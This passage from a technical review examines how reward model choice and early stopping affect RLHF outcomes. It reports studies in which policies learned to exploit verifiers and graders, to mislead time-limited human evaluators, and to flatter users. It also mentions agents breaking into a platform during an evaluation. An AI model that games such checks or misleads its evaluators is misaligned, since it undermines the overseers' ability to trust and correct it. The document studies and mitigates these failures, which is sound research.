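| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

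The team scaled each model's scores to have a variance of one across all prompts and responses. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a model's total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others, whatever the response. Policy gradient can't use those differences, since RLOO compares responses to the same prompt.

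The runs lasted six epochs by the software's count. The next table shows how each property correlates with the gains after the first epoch, which is half a pass over the prompts. The last column gives the range over four repetitions with 1B policies, in which the team varied the fine-tuning data, the true reward and how it scaled the scores.

| Property of the reward model | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Gain in true reward, 1B policies |
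|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.26 to 0.41 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 | 0.05 to 0.42 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.93 | −0.51 | −0.51 to 0.03 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

The correlation of 0.98 is partly an artifact of scale, because if two policies improve equally, the one whose reward model spreads its scores more widely within each prompt will show the larger gain in proxy reward. The correlations with true reward don't have this problem, but each is based on only six reward models, and the link with variance alone was much weaker for the 1B policies.

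Only one ranking of the six models by true gain after the first epoch fits the published rank correlations. The 50% on-policy model came first, followed by the 75% model, the 100% model (which had the highest variance), the 25% model, the perfectly accurate model, and the model trained only on UltraFeedback responses. Ranking the five trained models by variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so comparing these five can't show which of the two explains the gains. The evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy comes mostly from the perfectly accurate model, which was artificial, and from the runs that used the true reward itself.

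In those runs, training on a proxy raised the true reward more during the first couple of epochs than training on the true reward did. Razin and colleagues report that with a proxy the true reward levelled off sooner, and that it could fall if training went on long enough.

### How run length reverses the ranking

The four-response example has the same reversal. The table gives the policy's average true reward under the idealised update from the egg-boiling example, where $t$ is the amount of optimisation.

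| $t$ | Trained on model A | Trained on model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Model B is far better for a short run because most of its large score gaps favour the better response. It can't raise the policy much above 0.4, since it scores the second-best response highest. Model A barely improves the policy at first, but eventually leads it to settle on the best response. A team that compared the two at $t=4$ and then trained until $t=100$ would have chosen the wrong model.

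The ranking also depends on how the team defines the stopping point. At a KL distance of about 1.2 nats, the policy trained on model A has a true reward of 0.87 and the one trained on model B only 0.41, although the first needs nearly 70 times as much optimisation to reach that distance. Razin and colleagues found the same tendency in their language models, where policies trained on accurate reward models had usually moved less far from the initial policy at a given true reward. A team that stops at a fixed KL distance should therefore give more weight to accuracy than one that stops after a fixed number of steps.

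A team should choose the reward model and stopping point together, by comparing combinations of the two. If computing time limits the run to one pass over the prompts, the team should compare the true reward each reward model leads to after one pass. If it has enough computing time to train until quality peaks, it should compare the peaks, which may occur at different times.

### Different policies need different reward models

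Razin and colleagues also trained several policies against four public reward models for about one pass over the prompts. RewardBench is a widely used leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy. The table shows the 1B policies' average gain in true reward over three runs.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
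| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | **0.124** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | **0.176** | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | **0.320** | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each of the three policies had a different best reward model, although the top two for Pythia were too close to separate. The RewardBench leader was best for only one policy. It had the highest average gain with all three larger policies, which had about 3B parameters, but for the Instruct version the differences were within the variation between runs.

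High variance alone was no better as a guide, because it speeds up optimisation towards whatever the reward model favours, including responses it wrongly scores highly. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward for all three 1B policies. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses, and it produced the smallest gain in true reward for two of the three.

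### Would rescaling the scores remove the problem?

Multiplying model A's scores by 100 would let the policy reach at $t=1$ the point it would otherwise reach at $t=100$. Model A would then beat model B from the start. This suggests that low variance is only a matter of units, and that a team could correct it by rescaling the rewards or raising the learning rate.

Razin and colleagues reply that real training estimates the gradient from samples. When the variance is low, noise can dominate the estimate, and larger rewards amplify the noise too. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends. This may also be because the team used the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying every score by the same number therefore barely changes the updates, except that it makes the KL penalty relatively weaker.

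In one of the 1B repetitions, the team tested the objection more directly by rescaling every reward model to the same average variance within prompts. The original variance still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.28 with the gain in true reward, compared with 0.94 and 0.41 under the usual scaling. Rescaling evidently doesn't make the reward models equivalent. The first theorem can't explain the remaining differences, because it gives the same minimum time for all the models once their average variances are equal. The original variance may partly reflect something that rescaling doesn't change, such as how evenly the useful score gaps are spread across prompts.

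The artificial model is clearly uneven in this way, because its scores are 1,000 times too small on half the prompts. Multiplying all the scores by one factor can't correct this. GRPO can, because it normally divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores, which cancels the factor of 0.001. But GRPO also makes tiny gaps count as much as large ones. For a pair of responses, scores of 0.500 and 0.501 lead to the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1, even if the smaller gap is only noise.

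Razin and colleagues repeated the public-model experiment with GRPO. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was again best for Pythia, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B again had the highest average for Llama 3.2 Instruct. For the fine-tuned Llama policy, RM-Tulu-V2-8B no longer led, and the gains from all four reward models lay between 0.274 and 0.290, which is within the variation between runs. These results give some support to matching the reward model to the policy. They don't test whether a perfectly accurate reward model with low reward variance still trains the policy slowly under GRPO, because the experiment didn't include the artificial model.

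### Methods that raise the variance

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, change the scores before GRPO uses them. For each prompt, their method finds new scores $z_1\ge z_2\ge\dots\ge z_n$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n p_i z_i^2,$$

where the responses are sorted from highest to lowest original score and $p_i$ is the initial policy's probability for response $i$, rescaled to add up to one within the group. The new scores have to keep the same weighted average and stay within a fixed range. Because the average is fixed, maximising this sum maximises the variance.

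The solution gives each response one of at most three scores: the maximum, the minimum or a single value in between. Suppose four equally probable responses have scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and the allowed range is −1 to 1. The new scores are 1, 1, 0.2 and −1. The average is still 0.3, but the variance rises from 0.075 to 0.67. No pair reverses order, but the best two responses are now tied, so the policy can no longer learn which is better.

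Yang and colleagues tested the method on a Pythia policy, using two of the public reward models from the previous experiment and ArmoRM as the true reward. They ran each version four times, with one pass over the prompts and eight responses per prompt in each run. After the same number of steps, training with the adjusted scores gave a clearly higher true reward than ordinary GRPO on both training and test prompts, with almost no extra compute.

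The higher variance can't be the whole reason, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation afterwards. In the example, the advantages change from 1.10, 0.73, −0.37 and −1.46 to 0.86, 0.86, −0.12 and −1.59, so their pattern differs but their overall spread is the same. The weights $p_i$ may also matter. Whole-response probabilities vary enormously, and a response that is 10 nats more probable than each of the other seven gets over 99.9% of the weight. Its score then hardly changes, while the method pushes every higher-scoring response towards the maximum and every lower-scoring one towards the minimum.

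The experiments ended after one pass, so they don't show whether the true reward peaks earlier with the adjusted scores. If the adjustment speeds up learning from a flawed reward model, it may speed up reward hacking too.

Another approach selects prompts with high reward variance and leaves the scores unchanged. *MMR1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, uses this method. It proves that, for a basic form of policy gradient, the expected improvement in the training reward from a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But when the reward comes from a learned model, some prompts may have high variance because the model badly misjudges certain responses. Selecting those prompts would give the reward model's errors more influence.

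Razin and colleagues suggest training the reward model to put larger margins between preferred and rejected responses, but they leave open how best to do this.

### Errors that help a short run

Training on an accurate reward can also be slow for reasons other than low variance. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses even when it trains on the true reward.

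Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many bad responses with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. Policy gradient multiplies each response's advantage by its probability, so the mediocre response's logit grows at $0.3\times1.24=0.372$ and the excellent one's at $0.01\times1.44=0.0144$. The mediocre response gains so quickly that the excellent one at first becomes less probable. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the excellent one gains probability from the start.

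Shang and colleagues prove that mistakenly scoring a mediocre response low can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes exact gradients and responses that share no features. But if a short run never samples the excellent response, the low score only removes an improvement the run could have made.

A similar effect occurred when Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. Some other pairs of instructions had the opposite result, so partial credit isn't always harmful.

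Shang and colleagues also classify errors on very improbable responses as benign, and here the length of the run is decisive. They prove that training on the proxy and training on the true reward keep the policy within a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ (a difference of at most $\epsilon$ in the probability of any set of responses) up to time $T$ if the misjudged responses have an initial probability of at most

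$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error in the scores and $B$ is the maximum length of the vectors that describe the responses. With $\epsilon=0.05$, $\Delta=2$ and $B=1$, an error that affects one response in 1,000 is guaranteed to be harmless only until $T\approx0.39$. If it affects one in a million, the guarantee extends to about 1.08. The real effect may stay small for much longer, but an error that is harmless in a short run can dominate a long one, as the rare wrong answer does in the egg example. For a short run, the reward model's accuracy on common responses matters more than its accuracy on rare ones.

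### What this means for leaderboards

Most leaderboards rank reward models by accuracy on a fixed set of responses, without considering the policy or run length. That suits best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

A reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much policy gradient training will raise the true reward. Shang and colleagues trained four policies against 13 reward models and compared several versions of accuracy with the gain in true reward. One new version ignores a ranking mistake if all the worse responses still score below the policy's current average, since such responses are unlikely to gain probability. It usually predicted the gains better than standard accuracy did, but no version had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gains in the main experiments,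 and some correlations were negative.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), an update of the original leaderboard, similarly found that its scores strongly predicted best-of-n performance, but that results after RLHF also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same base model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained reward models of 7B to 72B parameters, found RewardBench scores useful overall but concluded that susceptibility to reward hacking affected the outcome more.

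*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their judgements, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2, and were within 0.6 points on two other benchmarks. In RLHF, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models capture individual preferences, claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. This claim is about personalised responses, so it may not hold for RLHF in general.

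A team can use a leaderboard to draw up a shortlist and then test the candidates on its own policy. Razin and colleagues measured variance and accuracy on 10 responses to each of 500 prompts, which takes 5,000 scores per reward model plus a trusted judge to supply the correct rankings. Even these measures predicted true reward unevenly, so the team should also run a pilot with each of the top few candidates and compare the resulting policies using a signal that doesn't come from any of the reward models. Each pilot has to be as long as the planned run, because the best reward model after one pass may not be the best after three.

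## When does early stopping fail as a safeguard?

Early stopping protects a policy only if the run produces a checkpoint better than the initial policy and the team can recognise it. Some runs never produce one. In others, whoever judges the checkpoints misses the same errors as the reward model. Even stopping at a well-chosen point does not fix the reward model's flaw.

### When quality falls from the start

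*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment in which training made a policy steadily less correct. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each response. The policy had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table. An answer was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the verifier checked just the last two. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the policy could pass by copying the hint.

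Before GRPO, the policy, Qwen2-0.5B, was trained on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of test responses that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred with all five seeds. With a different starting mixture, the correct share fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

If $p$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong, correctness is $p(1-q)$. It changes at the rate

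$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[p(1-q)\big]=(1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}-p\,\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

The first term is the gain from producing more acceptable responses, and the second is the loss from more of them being wrong. In the main experiment, $q$ rose from 56% to 98%, so the loss far outweighed the gain.

Under the idealised update from the egg-boiling example, correctness would have risen towards 44%, because correct and copied answers earn the same reward and their ratio would have stayed fixed. Moya and colleagues give two reasons why a real policy can do worse. First, wrong answers that pass contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are. Second, all responses depend on the same weights, so an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour copied answers even more.

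None of the checkpoints with reported figures beat the initial policy. The researchers also tested the policy after 5, 10 and 20 rounds, and average correctness fell across these tests. They could have missed a brief improvement in the first few rounds, and each test covered only 32 responses per seed, so a single response could shift a seed's score by about three percentage points.

The experiment was also small and contrived. Each run sampled only 320 responses, there was no KL penalty, and the researchers had deliberately taught the policy to copy the hint. In their simulations with much simpler policies, the best stopping point depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose throughout, so it was best to finish the run. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so it was best to stop partway. At 50%, correctness fell from the start, so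 it was best not to train at all. If errors were heavy-tailed, there could also be no useful stopping point, since a policy could exploit them at a very small KL distance.

Early stopping still prevents harm in such a run if the team includes the initial policy among the candidates and compares them using a signal other than the verifier, but it brings no improvement. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't reveal the errors, because it would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Reading the responses would reveal them quickly, since when 56% of accepted responses are wrong, a sample of ten will almost certainly include at least one wrong answer.

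Such checks are more useful for training the policy than for choosing a checkpoint. Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, and used the results to steer the updates away from wrong answers. The final policy was correct 95.2% of the time. If they had used the same checks only to decide when to stop, they would have kept the initial policy, which was correct 30.5% of the time.

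### When the judges are misled too

A policy can also learn to persuade the people who judge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. For each question, the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. The researchers could check correctness separately against answers from annotators with no time limit and a full set of tests for each program.

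| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong responses accepted before PPO | Wrong responses accepted after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. If half of a policy's answers are wrong and evaluators accept 70% of those instead of 47%, approval rises by 11.5 points even though no more answers are correct. A team that chose between the two policies by human approval would have preferred the trained one every time. In programming, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and still made more mistakes, so less effort doesn't explain that result.

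Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the experiment. The code cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models didn't see the passages at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

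They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the proxy reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning must have made some difference. They also didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the corrected policy would still mislead people.

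Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique. They say that popular training software often cuts long inputs short and people with limited time can't check a long article either. Their study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to mislead, but better evidence of what happens when neither the reward model nor the evaluators can check the answers. In that situation, human approval is a poor signal for when to stop training.

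Later work has found a similar pattern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top evaluator rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than annotators.

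Teams can reduce the problem by checking fewer responses more thoroughly. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, even a modest set of questions with reliable answers would have shown that correctness was flat while approval rose. This works only for tasks where someone can establish the right answer. Looking inside the model was a poor substitute, since a method that detected deliberately planted bugs almost perfectly did little better than chance on the trained policy's errors.

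### One stopping point for several goals

Early stopping selects a single checkpoint for every kind of prompt and every quality the developers want to improve, but performance on these can peak at different times, as it did across benchmarks in Ivison and colleagues' three-epoch run. The onset of reward hacking also varied substantially among the six kinds that *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced in models trained against written scoring criteria.

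The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to unpenalised runs gives a rough estimate of how much true reward is lost by using a single stopping point when different kinds of prompt peak at different times. Suppose the true reward peaks after 100 steps on one kind of prompt and after 400 on another, with equally large peak gains. If both kinds matter equally, the best single stopping point is at about 132 steps, which keeps 95% of the peak gain on the first kind and 70% on the second. Stopping at 400 steps would leave the policy far worse than the initial one on the first kind. A compromise is therefore tolerable in this example, but it has to be much closer to the earlier peak.

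In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained policies on combinations of rewards. They found that the correlation between the rewards affected the score beyond which each one stopped being a useful guide to quality. Instead of choosing a single stopping point, they make that score the reward's target. Training then keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while bringing every reward to its target.

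To do this, the algorithm gives each reward $r_i$ an adjustable weight $\mu_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier. For fixed weights, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_i \mu_i r_i(y)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

While a reward is below its target, its weight rises. Once the reward overshoots, its weight falls and can become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down. One reward can therefore stop growing while another continues to improve.

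In the ideal case, the best policy for fixed weights is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\sum_i\mu_i r_i(y)}$. With only one reward, this is the policy from the egg-boiling example at $t=\mu$, so the method gives the same result as stopping early. With two or more rewards, the method has an advantage over early stopping because it can optimise each reward by a different amount.

Teams still need a way to set the targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reimplemented the method with a single reward model. The researchers trained several policies without a KL penalty, compared their proxy scores with a gold model's scores and used the most cautious value as the target. A team without a gold model would need human evaluations, and would have to repeat the work for each new reward model.

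Similar methods are now common in safety training, where a constraint usually sets a minimum score for harmlessness. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which alternates between updating the policy and adjusting the weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the standard guarantees hold only on average over a run, whereas a developer releases a single policy.

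A target for the average score can also hide differences between prompts. If quality begins to fall above a score of 2, a policy can still average 2 by scoring 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, where quality has already begun to fall. To prevent this, a team would need separate targets for different kinds of prompt.

### When hacking takes over between evaluations

Scheduled evaluations can miss the peak in true reward if reward hacking spreads quickly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability in simulated environments with flawed rewards. In some cases, a small increase in capability led to a different kind of behaviour and a sharp drop in true reward. Such a shift can occur between models of different sizes as well as during a single training run.

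An early evaluation can be misleading. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), coding models trained with GRPO went through three phases. For about the first ten steps, they tried to exploit the tests and failed. They then mostly attempted real solutions until about step 25, when they found a working exploit, which dominated the rest of training. Both models in the study followed this pattern with five random seeds each. A team that evaluated them at steps 10 and 20 would have concluded that the problem was going away.

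Deng and colleagues found that a policy that showed little hacking at the start could discover an exploit and rapidly amplify it. Even their simulator can't predict exactly when this will begin in a particular run.

Reward hacking doesn't always begin abruptly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a gradual rise and reports a range of possible onset steps, because the step depends on the threshold used. Wen and colleagues compared only the policies before and after training, so their results can't show a sudden jump in behaviour, although *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites them as an example of one.

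Smooth growth can also look sudden when evaluations are far apart. In the egg-boiling example, a team that evaluated only at $t=0$, 3 and 6 would measure true rewards of 0.40, 0.84 and −0.01. Wrong answers become steadily more common, but nearly all their effect on quality occurs between the last two evaluations.

More frequent checks solve much of this problem. If training doubles the odds of an exploit every five steps, exploits grow from 1% to half of all responses in about 33 steps, so a check every ten steps gives the team at least three chances to notice. The policy generates responses throughout training anyway, so the team can inspect those with little extra effort. If the team has saved checkpoints, a late discovery usually wastes computing time but doesn't reduce the quality of the final model.

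Reverting to an earlier checkpoint can't undo harm that a policy has already caused, which matters for agents that can reach real systems. Deng and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation.

### What stopping leaves undone

Stopping at the peak leaves in place the flaw that causes the later decline. In the egg-boiling example, true reward is near its maximum at $t=3$, but by then the policy gives the long, wrong answer 4.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% at the start. If that answer could seriously hurt someone, the checkpoint with the best average quality might be unacceptable. A second round of training against the same reward model would continue from where the first stopped, and another three units of $t$ would raise the wrong answer's share to half of all responses.

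Stopping also gives up improvements that further training could have brought with a better reward or a different method. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with an exploitable grader. Their method trains the policy under one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) and penalises changes to its behaviour when that prompt is absent. The table gives the results under the training prompt.

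| Training | Correct solutions | Responses that exploited the grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| GRPO with the new penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The new penalty kept most of the improvement and nearly eliminated the exploits, whereas the ordinary penalty lost most of the improvement. Ordinary GRPO also produced more correct solutions than the initial policy even though half its responses were exploits, so a team that measured only accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training.

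The gain lost by stopping early may be smaller than it appears in the table. Without a system prompt, the untrained model already solved 43.3% of the problems, and the new method raised this only to 45.1%. The results also varied by several points between runs. Zhao and colleagues didn't test an early-stopped run, so their results don't show how much of the improvement an earlier checkpoint would have kept.

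In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the policy learn the exploit and then remove that behaviour. They add two sets of neurons to the model. When a monitor flags a response as an exploit, the update changes only one of the sets, which they delete after training. On an arithmetic task with Qwen3-8B, the resulting policy solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the initial one and almost never exploited the reward, even though the monitor recognised only one of three kinds of exploit. When they instead subtracted reward for flagged responses, the policy learned a different exploit that the monitor missed, and used it on about 26% of prompts.

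This method needs more than a stopping rule does. Ward and colleagues had a monitor that reliably caught one kind of exploit, and they also trained the policy on a separate coding task without loopholes at the same time, but many teams have neither the monitor nor such a task. Two of the three ordinary runs in the study, which had no protection, collapsed, and saved checkpoints would have limited that damage with almost no extra effort.

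Changing the training data can also make a long run safer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that training on easier programming problems reduced reward hacking and preserved the improvement in performance. Doubling these runs from 400 to 800 steps did not significantly change either hacking or performance, so stopping at 400 steps would have saved computing time but would not have prevented further hacking.

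Early stopping is easy enough to use alongside these measures. A team needs only saved checkpoints and a trustworthy evaluation, and it doesn't have to know what the flaw is. To repair the reward, the team has to find the flaw first, and checkpoints from after the peak can help it do so. In the egg-boiling example, a sample of 20 responses from the policy at $t=6$ would contain about ten long, wrong answers that people could label for the next reward model. Finding ten among the initial policy's responses would take a sample of about 10,000.
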